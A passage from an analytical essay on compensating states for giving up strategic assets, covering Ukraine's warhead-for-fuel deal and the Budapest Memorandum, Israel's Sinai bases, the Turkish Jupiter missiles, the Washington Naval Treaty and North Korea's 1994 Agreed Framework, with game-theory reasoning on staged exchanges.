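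This comes to half a tonne of LEU for each warhead, or less if Ukraine sent more than the minimum. A rough check suggests that the ratio reflected the uranium in the weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives an average of 15 kilograms of HEU per warhead. According to the environmental group Bellona (2005), Russia had made 7,350 tonnes of LEU from 250 tonnes of HEU by 2005 for its later sales to the United States, or about 29 tonnes of LEU per tonne of HEU. At that rate, 15 kilograms of HEU yields about 440 kilograms of LEU, and half a tonne of LEU corresponds to 17 kilograms of HEU. The comparison is approximate because the average covers many types of warhead and the annex sets no enrichment level for the fuel, but it suggests that the fuel included little, if any, payment beyond the value of the material.

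Ukraine had to send away only about a tenth of its strategic warheads in the first ten months, but in that time it also had to remove the warheads from all 46 SS-24s, the missiles that Ukrainians interested in a nuclear future most wanted to keep. The SS-19s were nearing obsolescence and used a volatile liquid propellant, and an American official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) described broad agreement in Ukraine that they should go. Ukraine therefore gave up its most useful missiles early, but it could withhold the warheads still in storage if the fuel deliveries stopped.

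In February 1994, Ukraine and Russia agreed on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel, and the Rada ratified START I again, this time without the conditions it had attached before. The first 60 warheads left in March. Ukraine complained at first that Russia was slow to ship the fuel, which began to arrive in April. The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl* reported that the first train carried 120 fuel assemblies for the Chernobyl power station. After minor delays on both sides, the last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996.

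### Where the money came from

Russia could afford to pay partly because the United States had agreed to buy uranium from Soviet warheads. Thomas Neff of MIT had proposed the purchase, which became known as "Megatons to Megawatts". Under an agreement of February 1993 and a contract of 1994, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by 2013 and sell the resulting low-enriched uranium for American power stations. Bellona gives the planned price as $12 billion, including about $4 billion for the natural uranium component.

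If the later tranches kept to the ratio of the first, Ukraine's 1,900 warheads would have brought it about 950 tonnes of LEU. The American contract implies a price of roughly $0.8 million per tonne of LEU, assuming each tonne of HEU yields 29 tonnes of LEU. All of Ukraine's fuel would then have been worth somewhat less than $800 million, or about $400,000 per warhead. The Deseret News reported a figure of the same order, $1 billion, at the time. These figures are only a guide because they exclude the cost of making the uranium into fuel assemblies. Kudrik (1997) put Ukraine's fuel bill after the exchange at some $300 million a year, and by that measure the arsenal paid for between two and three years of fuel.

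Ukraine's strategic warheads held perhaps 30 tonnes of HEU, about 6% of what the United States had agreed to buy from Russia. Russia could therefore meet its obligation to Ukraine with a small part of the income it expected from the sale. American officials had also told Russia that the purchase would go ahead only if Ukraine was fairly compensated, so Russia risked losing the sale if it did not share the proceeds.

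The income would arrive too late for the first tranche, however. Russia had to start making fuel almost immediately, and its atomic energy ministry was short of cash. The United States made its first purchase, 6 tonnes of HEU, only in mid-1995, according to Bellona (1997), and bought another 12 tonnes in 1996. The $60 million advance covered this gap. At the contract price, 100 tonnes of LEU was worth about $82 million, so the advance was nearly three-quarters of the value of the first delivery. The United States would deduct it from later payments. By advancing the money a year or two early and accepting the risk that Russia would fail to deliver, Washington removed the obstacle to a simultaneous exchange.

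### Debt relief and dismantling aid

In February 1994, Russia and Ukraine agreed on debt relief of between $400 million and $520 million for the tactical warheads, but more than two years later they still had no final document. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine May Get Compensation for Tactical Nuclear Warheads* reported in May 1996 that they had agreed in principle on $450 million, to be deducted from an energy debt of about $4 billion. Some Ukrainian officials thought Russia was also linking the money to Ukraine's naval bases in Sevastopol. The dispute threatened to stop the last warhead shipments, and the two sides settled it just before the deadline. Ukraine would have been in a weaker position if it had already sent all the warheads.

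If there were 2,500 tactical warheads, $450 million works out at $180,000 each, less than half the estimate for a strategic warhead. The real value of the $450 million was probably lower still. Strobe Talbott, a senior American negotiator, had argued in 1993 that Russia was unlikely to collect the debt and so might as well trade it for something. The concession therefore cost Russia little, and Ukraine gained only as much as it would otherwise have had to pay.

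American aid covered the destruction of the missiles, silos and bombers through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991 to help the Soviet successor states secure and dismantle their weapons. Congress first authorised $400 million, later raised this to $800 million and added another $400 million for the 1994 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ukraine was to receive at least $175 million. By April 1996, the United States had committed almost $400 million to Ukraine, mostly for eliminating strategic weapons and their supporting infrastructure. Some of the money paid for housing for officers whose units had closed.

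Washington had at first refused to release this aid until the Rada ratified START I and approved joining the NPT. In June 1993, it offered to start releasing it once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles. Ukraine's government could then receive aid for a partial step that it could take without waiting for the Rada.

Most of this aid covered costs that disarmament created, so it did not make Ukraine richer in the way that free fuel did. But it also covered some expenses Ukraine would have faced anyway, since the SS-19s were ageing and someone would have had to dispose of them.

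### What the payment left out

Fuel, debt relief and dismantling aid together came to about $1.6 billion. The uranium had a market price, and contractors could estimate the cost of blowing up a silo, but the formula included nothing for deterrence, which had no market price. Ukraine instead received political assurances about its security, which the Budapest Memorandum formalised in December 1994.

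Many Ukrainians have since concluded that their country made a terrible bargain. United24 Media titled its account *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace and Got Russia's War Instead*. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, some people in the West also came to believe that Ukraine should have kept a deterrent. In 1991, some officials in the George H. W. Bush administration had already thought that Ukrainian nuclear weapons could protect the country against a resurgent Russia. Secretary of State James Baker disagreed because he saw no value in nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours, and nobody in the government challenged him.

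Pifer replies in his Brookings article that keeping the arsenal was never a real option. Ukraine could not refurbish the warheads, build new ones or produce tritium. It might have maintained a few weapons for a time at enormous cost, but with growing doubts about whether they were safe and would work. The Belfer Center paper puts more weight on the political consequences. Ukraine would have lost desperately needed economic assistance, including from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and Russia might have used force before Ukraine had a working deterrent. On this view, Ukraine could have lost its independence if it had tried to seize control of the weapons.

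These arguments are strong for 1994 but weaker as a claim about what was technically possible, since the Belfer Center paper itself says that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts fairly quickly. A small force that lasted into the 2000s is conceivable, but Ukraine would first have had to survive a period of isolation with a shrinking economy and weapons it did not yet control.

Even if Ukraine could not have kept a usable arsenal, it may still have received too little. The Trilateral Statement removed some 1,240 warheads from missiles designed to strike the United States and cleared the way for START I. These gains were probably worth far more to Washington than the few hundred million dollars it spent. Ukraine was paid the market value of the uranium, so the buyers kept most of the difference. A tougher Ukrainian government might have obtained more money, though Clinton's warning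 in Kyiv suggests that it would also have run a serious risk. Delay had disadvantages too, because the weapons were ageing and the success of Russian nationalists in the December 1993 elections made Western support more urgent.

Ukraine also received some benefits outside the formula. In March 1994, the United States said it intended to provide $700 million in aid, including the money for dismantling. By the end of the decade, Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American assistance. Pifer argues that much of this cooperation would not have happened if the warheads had stayed in Ukraine. It is hard to say how much of the aid was payment for the warheads, since Washington had other reasons to support a large new state between Russia and central Europe.

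Russia delivered fuel while the warheads were leaving, which avoided the danger of paying in yearly instalments for something Ukraine could not take back. By 1997 Ukraine was buying its fuel again, and Russia had no further payments to withhold. But Russia still had to keep its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine had no warheads left to hold back if Russia broke it.

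## Replacing what the asset did

Fuel and debt relief compensated Ukraine for the uranium in its warheads, but neither would help it against an invasion. Negotiators can try to address this kind of problem by working out what purpose an asset serves for its holder, then looking for a safer replacement. For example, the United States promised North Korea new power reactors in place of ones that could produce plutonium for weapons, and Iran received natural uranium when it shipped out enriched uranium in 2015.

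Replacing what an asset did can make a deal possible when cash alone cannot. Suppose an asset is worth 10 a year to its holder and does its rival 9 a year of harm. Leaving aside the cost of rebuilding, no cash price works, because the holder needs at least 10 and the rival will pay at most 9. Now suppose a replacement would be worth 7 a year to the holder, cost the rival 2 a year to supply and do the rival 1 a year of harm. Both sides gain if the rival supplies it and adds a payment of between 3 and 6 a year.

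A replacement can compensate a state for giving up an asset only if it does the asset's job, or enough of it. It must also be in place before the state gives up the asset, because even a short gap may be dangerous. And it must be hard for the supplier to withdraw, since the state will have nothing left to bargain with once the asset is gone.

### Air bases and oil for Israel

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return all of it in the March 1979 peace treaty. This meant giving up two large air bases, Etzion and Eitam, and its remaining Sinai oil. The United States supplied most of what Israel received in their place.

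The United States and Israel first had to settle how much to replace. In December 1978 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* that the Sinai bases held up to four squadrons, or 120 aircraft. Israel had planned to expand to five squadrons in 1979 and eventually to eight. It asked for room for five within three years, which would have required three new bases in the Negev desert at about $1.5 billion. Brown recommended paying to house only the four squadrons already in Sinai, which required two bases at $1.045 billion. His recommendation of two bases was adopted, and Israeli contractors built a third base.

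Brown also set out ways to finance the work, from a grant to a long-term loan for the whole sum. In the *Special International Security Assistance Act of 1979*, Congress authorised a grant of $800 million, about three-quarters of Brown's estimate, and left Israel to pay the rest. It also guaranteed $2.2 billion in military loans to Israel, repayable over at least 30 years, with no principal due for the first ten. The United States usually forgave about half of its military loans to Israel in this period, but according to GAO, the congressional audit office, the Sinai loans were an exception. Much of the package was therefore debt, and Congress acknowledged in the Act that it might later have to ease the terms.

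Israel worried most about timing. In a letter quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to Cooperate with Israel on Construction of Two New Air Bases*, Brown acknowledged that Israel did not think it could safely give up the old bases before their replacements were ready. The last Israeli forces were to leave in April 1982. Brown thought Israeli firms lacked the experience and capacity to finish in time, so he wanted the Pentagon to manage the project and a foreign contractor to build it, with half the money available in the first year. Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, said Washington had promised alternative installations if the bases were late, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Promises to Israel Cited*.

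The first squadron landed at Ovda, north of Eilat, in November 1981, five months before the deadline, as The Press reported in *Israelis get base* (1981). Israel had usable runways in time, but builders were still working on the two American-built bases, which the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Air Force Taking over New Negev Air Bases* described as far from complete.

The United States could not take the bases back once it had built them on Israeli soil. More than four decades later, *Basing for Success* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy institute JINSA, proposed basing American forces at Ovda. The United States still had other kinds of influence. Israeli documents cited by GAO show that American aid funded 37% of Israel's defence budget in the 1982 fiscal year, so although Israel owned the bases, it relied on the United States for much of the air power that operated from them.

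The Sinai desert had also kept Egypt's army far from Israeli towns, and new runways could not replace that buffer. Limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai kept the army at a distance instead. Egypt could station only civil police near the border, alongside international observers, and it agreed to use the two surrendered airfields for civilian purposes.

The oil commitment was a narrow promise to help Israel if it could not buy oil elsewhere. Sharp (2014) explains in *1979 Memorandum of Agreement between the United States and Israel on Oil* that Sinai's fields had met most of Israel's needs after 1967. Israel returned some of them in 1975, when Washington first made the promise. In the 1979 talks, the Americans offered to continue it for five years and Dayan asked for twenty, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Carter approved fifteen. Dayan also wanted a right to buy oil directly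 from Egypt, and the treaty allowed Israel to bid for Egypt's surplus on the same terms as other buyers.

The promise protected Israel against a shortage but did not replace the income from the fields, since Israel would pay world prices for any American oil. If an embargo hit the United States too, Israel would share the shortage under the formula that applied to members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries. An October 1980 agreement defined the emergencies in which Israel could call for help. One such emergency was the loss of either of its two main suppliers, if Israel could not immediately replace it. Israel would then be entitled to oil equal to 120 days of that supplier's deliveries. Congress had already exempted exports to Israel from a ban on exporting Alaskan oil, so that the government could legally keep the promise.

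The oil agreement took effect on 25 November 1979, the day Israel handed over its last Sinai field. The United States and Israel later extended it to 2014, and Israel appears never to have invoked it. The extensions show that the United States remained willing to make the promise, but nobody knows how it would have acted in a severe shortage that also affected American drivers.

### Submarines for the missiles in Turkey

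In October 1962 President Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. In return, the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, which the United States also promised not to invade. Turkey would lose the Jupiters but took no part in this bargain. The United States had to persuade it to accept their removal without admitting that it had already promised the Soviet Union to remove them.

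Washington offered to replace Turkey's Jupiter missiles with Mediterranean patrols by submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles, and called the change "modernization". This was a good military argument because the Jupiters were obsolete and stood on fixed sites that an enemy could easily destroy, whereas a submarine at sea is hard to find. The Jupiters in Turkey also alarmed Moscow more than those elsewhere, so removing them made the replacement acceptable to the Soviets as well.

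But the Jupiters also showed that the United States would fight for Turkey. The Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, warned that removing them would hurt "confidence" in the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The Polaris submarines that replaced them were a poor substitute in this respect, because nobody could see them. Turkey asked to put its own personnel aboard. Washington refused, but agreed that Turkish and Italian officers at NATO headquarters would help choose targets for the Polaris missiles.

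Washington also promised early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons, and reversed planned cuts in military aid, according to the National Security Archive. Over the US Navy's objections, it arranged for a submarine to visit the port of Izmir, where it arrived on 14 April 1963, one day before the dismantling began. *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, an account of the operation, quotes an Ankara headline, "Submarine Which Scares Soviets Is In Izmir". Turks welcomed the visit but resented being informed of the decision instead of consulted.

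The submarines arrived roughly on schedule. The Wilson Center's *JCS Message 8569* (1963) records plans to have one in the Mediterranean by 28 March and another by 10 April. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April. The submarines did not immediately fill the gap, because planners would need about 90 days to reassign the targets the Jupiters had covered. General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, opposed the withdrawal as "weakening our nuclear capability". Other officers expected new land-based missiles to make the shortage less important after July.

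Secrecy made the exchange possible for Kennedy, who did not want to appear to have traded away an ally's missiles under threat. Even the Air Force officers who dismantled the Jupiters did not know about the deal, and the State Department told its embassies to discourage comparisons with Cuba. Secrecy also weakened Turkey's bargaining position, because Turkish officials did not know that Washington had given Moscow a deadline. They could have asked for much more if they had known. The former Turkish leader İsmet İnönü told parliament in 1970 that Turkey had learned of the deal. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the deal.

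Turkey also had no control over the submarines. In June 1964, fourteen months after Turkey gave up the Jupiters, President Johnson warned its government that NATO might not defend it if it invaded Cyprus and the Soviet Union intervened. The Jupiters had been a visible sign of American protection, and Turkey now learned that this protection had conditions. Keeping the missiles would not have freed Turkey from its dependence on the United States, since firing them had also required American consent.

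### Fewer battleships and no new bases

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan a geographic advantage in place of ships. It set the tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength rather than the 60% this ratio gave it. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables to its delegation and saw that Japan would settle for 60%, so the Americans held out for that figure.

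Japan's condition was a ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific. In Article XIX, the three governments promised to maintain the status quo "with regard to fortifications and naval bases" (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii, Singapore or the main Japanese islands.

Naval planners of the time used a rule of thumb that a fleet loses a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sails from its base. Pearl Harbor is about 3,400 nautical miles from Japan, so an American fleet with a strength of 10 would arrive with about 7.0. From a fully equipped base on Guam, some 1,350 miles away, it would arrive with about 8.7. A Japanese fleet of 6 would have 86% of the strength of the fleet from Pearl Harbor, while the fleet of 7 that Japan's navy wanted would have only 80%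 of the strength of the one from Guam. On these rough figures, Japan was safer with the smaller fleet and no American base on Guam than with the larger fleet and a base there.

This replacement was also available at once, because the bases did not exist and nobody had to deliver anything. The United States could have withdrawn it by starting construction, but a major base takes years to build and Japan would have seen the work. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. Even then Congress was slow to act, and in 1939 it refused to fund improvements to Guam's harbour. So Japan continued to benefit from the ban after leaving the treaty, and its forces took Guam within days of entering the war in December 1941.

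So the arrangement worked for Japan, but it may not have reduced the danger to the other side. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Article XIX was intended to create a zone of peace but made Japan the region's dominant military power. The American loss is easy to exaggerate, however, because the United States probably traded away something it was never going to use. Congress would not pay for Guam in 1939, and it probably would not have built a great base there in the 1920s either.

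The negotiators applied the same logic to single ships. The original American proposal would have scrapped *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, donations from schoolchildren had largely paid for the ship, and Japan's delegates thought scrapping it would hurt public morale too much. Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship instead. To restore the balance, the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) let the United States complete two ships of the West Virginia class, after which it had to dispose of the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. Britain, which had no battleships under construction, gained the right to build two.

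The negotiators also softened the losses by letting the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships, which they would otherwise have scrapped, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The normal limit was 27,000 tons a ship, and Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* notes that the treaty placed no limit on aircraft. Carriers were still experimental, so they seemed a modest consolation for a lost battleship. By 1941 they were the more dangerous weapon, and both of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. If the technology is new, a replacement that looks harmless when the parties sign may later become dangerous.

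### A written promise to Ukraine

Ukraine received a security assurance, a political promise that is weaker than a treaty guarantee to defend a state. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to "respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also promised not to use economic coercion against Ukraine, and to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear state.

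The memorandum says much less about what would happen if one of them broke these promises. The signatories would "consult in the event a situation arises that raises a question concerning these commitments". They would also seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. That clause does not cover a conventional invasion, and Russia has a veto in the council.

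Ukraine had the signed assurance eighteen months before its last warheads left, but nothing stopped Russia from withdrawing it later.

Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014 and annexed it. It then armed separatists in eastern Ukraine and sent its own forces to support them. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March, but Russia's minister, who was also in the city, did not join them. The day before, President Putin had suggested that Ukraine's change of government had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions, weapons and money, but did not send troops to fight.

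Defenders of the memorandum reply that it was never presented as a guarantee. Pifer, who worked on the negotiations, explains that American officials deliberately chose the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for commitments such as those to NATO allies. Ukraine had wanted a stronger commitment and knew it had not received one. On this view, the United States and Britain kept their promises, since they respected Ukraine's borders and attended the consultations, and only Russia broke its word. The wording left some room for misunderstanding, because the Ukrainian and Russian titles use a word that normally means "guarantees", and all three language versions are equally valid.

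This defence is largely right about what Washington and London owed. It does not excuse Russia, which plainly promised in every language version to respect Ukraine's borders. Accepting the defence also means accepting that the memorandum could not make an invasion too dangerous to attempt, as many Ukrainians had hoped the warheads would. Ukraine had given up a possible future deterrent more than a working one, but the memorandum promised only consultations, which did not replace either.

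### Who supplies the replacement

The Negev bases lasted because Israel owned them and the United States had finished its part once the runways were in use. The oil commitment, the Polaris patrols and the Budapest assurances all depended on what the states providing them chose to do later. The ban on Pacific bases was also a promise. Breaking it would have taken years of visible construction, so Japan could have responded before it lost much, whereas Russia could break its promise to Ukraine in a few days.

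Ownership is only part of the explanation. The United States was Israel's ally and wanted the new bases to work, and Egypt had its own reasons to keep a peace that had returned its territory. Ukraine's most important promise came from Russia, the state it feared. Such a promise is likely to fail when it is needed, because the state that made it breaks it by attacking. A promise from a third party avoids this weakness, though the third party may still decide that helping would be too risky or expensive.

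By this reasoning, Ukraine should have asked for weapons of its own that threatened Russia less than nuclear missiles, such as air defences. But in 1994 it already had one of the largest conventional arsenals in Europe, inherited from the Soviet Union, and over the next two decades it sold or neglected much of that arsenal for lack of money. To last, the new weapons would have needed continued funding for upkeep, and Ukraine would have depended on someone to provide it.

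## Who delivers first: the 1994 agreement with North Korea

When a replacement takes years to build, one side has to act before receiving anything in return. If the state gives up its asset first, the supplier can abandon the work. If the supplier builds first, the state can take the new asset and keep the old one. Each side therefore wants the other to go first, and a deal that would benefit both may never start.

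The simplest way to avoid the problem of who delivers first is simultaneous exchange, as when two governments send prisoners across a bridge from opposite ends. This works only when both sides can deliver quickly. Operators can shut down a reactor in a day, but building a new one takes most of a decade.

The parties can also divide the exchange into tranches, as Russia and Ukraine did with warheads and reactor fuel.

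A third party could also hold the money or goods until both sides have done their part, as an escrow agent does for people buying a house. Both governments have to trust the holder to decide when to release them. The arrangement is fairly easy with money in a foreign bank but much harder with fuel rods on their owner's territory, because the owner can send the guards home.

Finally, a state may be willing to act first if it can reverse that step with little loss. If it stops a reactor and the other side fails to deliver, it can restart the reactor, having lost only the output in between. But the other side gets less for its money, because it is paying for a pause. Staged sanctions relief for Iran worked similarly, since governments could reimpose the sanctions they had lifted.

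### Ten steps in place of one

Suppose each side hands over something worth 70 to itself and 100 to the other, so each gains 30 from a completed exchange. In a single exchange, the side that goes first could lose the whole 70. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the most either side can lose by being cheated is one step, or 7.

Smaller steps also make cheating less tempting. A side that cheats keeps the 7 it owed but gives up a gain of 3 on every later step. Cheating at the first step would lose it 27, so it has good reason to deliver, but cheating at the eighth would lose it only 6, less than the 7 it keeps. A partner who expects cheating at the eighth step will not begin that step, which makes cheating attractive at the seventh. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step and could prevent the exchange from starting at all.

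The exchange can succeed if both sides expect something valuable to continue afterwards, such as trade or a good reputation. This later relationship has to be worth at least 7 to each side if the exchange is split into ten equal steps, and at least 70 if it takes place in a single step.

But equal steps are not always possible. If the last of ten steps carries half the value, the side that goes first in that step risks 35, and the later relationship has to be worth 35 too. Many disarmament deals are probably this uneven, since the last few warheads may matter most for deterrence. The payment can be just as uneven, because a nuclear power station produces no electricity until its reactor core is installed.

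### What the two sides promised

In 1994 North Korea had a small graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, estimated in Senate testimony that it had been producing about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998). North Korea was also expanding a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to a White House briefing (1995), the used fuel in storage held enough plutonium for five to six bombs, and two larger reactors under construction could have produced enough for dozens.

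The *Agreed Framework* (1994), which the two governments signed on 21 October, required North Korea to freeze all these facilities within a month under IAEA monitoring and eventually dismantle them. The United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003. These reactors use enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import, and are harder to use secretly to make plutonium for weapons. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.

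The agreement was generous in energy terms. The three graphite reactors would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts, and the two new ones would have about 2,000. Burning 500,000 tonnes of oil in a power station would supply roughly 210 megawatts for a year. The oil alone would therefore provide about forty times the capacity of the one reactor that was running, so North Korea was being compensated for reactors it had not finished. Senator Craig Thomas said at the 1998 hearing that nobody had been able to find a power grid leading out of the old plants.

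Formally, North Korea was to receive the new reactors on credit. According to USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), it would repay their cost without interest over 20 years, with nothing due for the first three. Discounted at 8% a year, the repayments on a $4.6 billion project would be worth about $2 billion when the reactors were completed. More than half the price was therefore a gift, even if North Korea paid every instalment.

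The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and deliver the oil. South Korea and Japan were to pay for nearly all the reactor project. The founding agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1995), made KEDO's work conditional on North Korean compliance.

The United States and North Korea also agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals and to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months. Washington would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and North Korea would begin a dialogue with the South.

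The agreement also set the order of the later steps. Once KEDO had built a "significant portion" of the project, but before it delivered key nuclear components, North Korea had to comply fully with its IAEA safeguards agreement. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* explains that this meant giving inspectors access to all its nuclear facilities and anything else they needed to work out how much material it had diverted in the past. The used fuel would leave the country as the key components began to arrive. North Korea would start dismantling the old reactors when the first new one was complete and finish when the second was complete.

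At most stages, each side still had something to withhold. North Korea could keep its old reactors until it had a working replacement, and KEDO could withhold the second new reactor until the old ones were gone. The weak point was the inspections, a step on which much of the value to both sides depended. North Korea would have to reveal how much plutonium it had before it received any electricity from the new reactors, giving up an uncertainty that might deter an attack. In return, it would get the parts that could turn a building site into a power station.

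### Promised and delivered

The table compares the promises in the *Agreed Framework* and later agreements with what happened. Information on the freeze comes from GAO (1998), the oil dates from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) and KEDO (2002), and the cancellation date from KEDO's chronology.

| Step | Responsible | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at five facilities | North Korea | 21 November 1994 | Late November 1994, until December 2002 |
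| First 50,000 tonnes of oil | United States | 21 January 1995 | January 1995 |
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | Both | 21 January 1995 | Limited American steps in 1995, wider easing in June 2000 |
| Reactor supply contract | United States, through KEDO | 21 April 1995 ("best efforts") | 15 December 1995 |
| 150,000 tonnes of oil, including the first 50,000 | KEDO | October 1995 | October 1995 |
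| 500,000 tonnes for 1996 | KEDO | October 1996 | October 1996 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 1997 | KEDO | October 1997 | January 1998 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 1998 | KEDO | October 1998 | February 1999 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 2000 | KEDO | October 2000 | February 2001 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 2001 | KEDO | October 2001 | February 2002 |
| Liaison offices | Both | No date | Never |
| Full account of past plutonium production | North Korea | Before key nuclear components | Never |
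| Two light-water reactors | KEDO | 2003 (target) | Excavation from September 2001, cancelled 31 May 2006 |
| Removal of used fuel | North Korea | With the first key components | Never |
| Dismantling of old reactors | North Korea | As the new reactors were completed | Never |

The early, easy steps happened on time. Oil deliveries then started to fall behind schedule, and the steps that depended on the reactors never came due.

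### Why the deliveries slipped

The oil was late mainly because KEDO had no secure income. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year and other countries to pay the rest. American diplomats approached 37 countries, with disappointing results. Kuwait refused repeatedly. KEDO began 1998 owing $47 million for oil it had already delivered, and that year's oil would cost another $55 million to $65 million.

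Deliveries were also irregular. According to GAO, North Korea received nothing in some months and 103,500 tonnes in October 1996, more than its ports could easily handle. KEDO did not give North Korea a provisional timetable for a year's deliveries until February 1999, and warned that the timing still depended on approval by foreign legislatures.

This was a commitment problem within the American government. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But he could not spend money without Congress's approval, and Republicans won control of both chambers less than three weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes Congress as generally very sceptical of the agreement.

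The reactors fell further behind than the oil. North Korea had objected to receiving a South Korean model, so the supply agreement referred to a design of "U.S.-origin". Negotiators then needed 14 detailed protocols, and had completed only five when the Congressional Research Service was expecting construction to begin in 1997. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, site work until late 1999 was done under a preliminary contract worth about $93 million. In July 1998 KEDO's members were still working out how to share the reactors' cost.

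North Korea caused some of the delay itself. In April 2000, during a dispute over contract terms, it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site. The main contractor eventually brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan and had to build extra housing for them. By the end of 2001 KEDO had spent over $745 million, about a sixth of the estimated cost, but it was still digging the foundations and the project was not yet producing any power for North Korea.

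Political relations improved slowly too. Rust Deming, a senior State Department official, told the 1998 hearing that Washington was ready to open a liaison office, but North Korea would not let it supply the office from South Korea, across the border. He also said incidents such as North Korean submarine incursions made it harder to win support for lifting sanctions.

When oil deliveries ran late in 1998, North Korea responded by beginning maintenance work at the closed reprocessing plant. The agreement allowed this and IAEA inspectors supervised it, but the work reminded Washington that North Korea could reverse the freeze.

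### From frozen reactors to a nuclear test

In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. They said their hosts had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. TribLive's *U.S. allowed fuel delivery to N. Korea* reported that the North Koreans had called the 1994 agreement "nullified" on 4 October, but that Washington still allowed a scheduled shipment of 43,500 tonnes of oil.

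In November, KEDO's board decided to stop the oil deliveries starting in December. Deming had warned the senators that "anything that is frozen is capable of being unfrozen". North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted the Yongbyon reactor, ending eight years of restraint.

By 1998 American and North Korean teams had packed nearly all the used fuel from Yongbyon into canisters, which the IAEA had sealed. The canisters stayed in North Korea, so the arrangement only partly resembled leaving the fuel with a third party. Once the inspectors had gone, nothing prevented the government from extracting enough plutonium for several bombs. In 2003 it said that it had finished reprocessing the fuel.

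KEDO continued building the reactors for most of 2003, then suspended the work in December. Its last eighty workers left on 8 January 2006, according to Brookings (2006), and the board cancelled the project in May. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Gallucci estimated in July 1998 that, without the agreement, the known facilities would probably have produced enough plutonium for about ten weapons by then. This fits the five or six bombs' worth in the stored fuel, plus one for each year the small reactor stood idle. By the same reckoning, the total would have reached 13 or 14 by the end of 2002. The agreement had a lasting effect on only about eight bombs' worth, because North Korea recovered the stored fuel when the agreement collapsed.

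The larger reactors could have made a much bigger difference. Gallucci thought that by 1998 they could have been producing enough plutonium for 25 or 30 weapons. North Korea would have had to finish them on time, which is doubtful given how badly its economy did in the 1990s. But it never completed them after 2002 either, so the freeze probably had a permanent effect that its negotiators had not counted on.

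The oil cost KEDO $49 million for the 1998 allotment and $91 million for deliveries in 2001, when prices were higher. In return, North Korea gave up making about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, left its stored fuel unused and did not finish its larger reactors. Gallucci thought sending more American forces to the region would have cost far more. Even if the agreement achieved only a delay, it was probably good value.

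### Cheating or underdelivery

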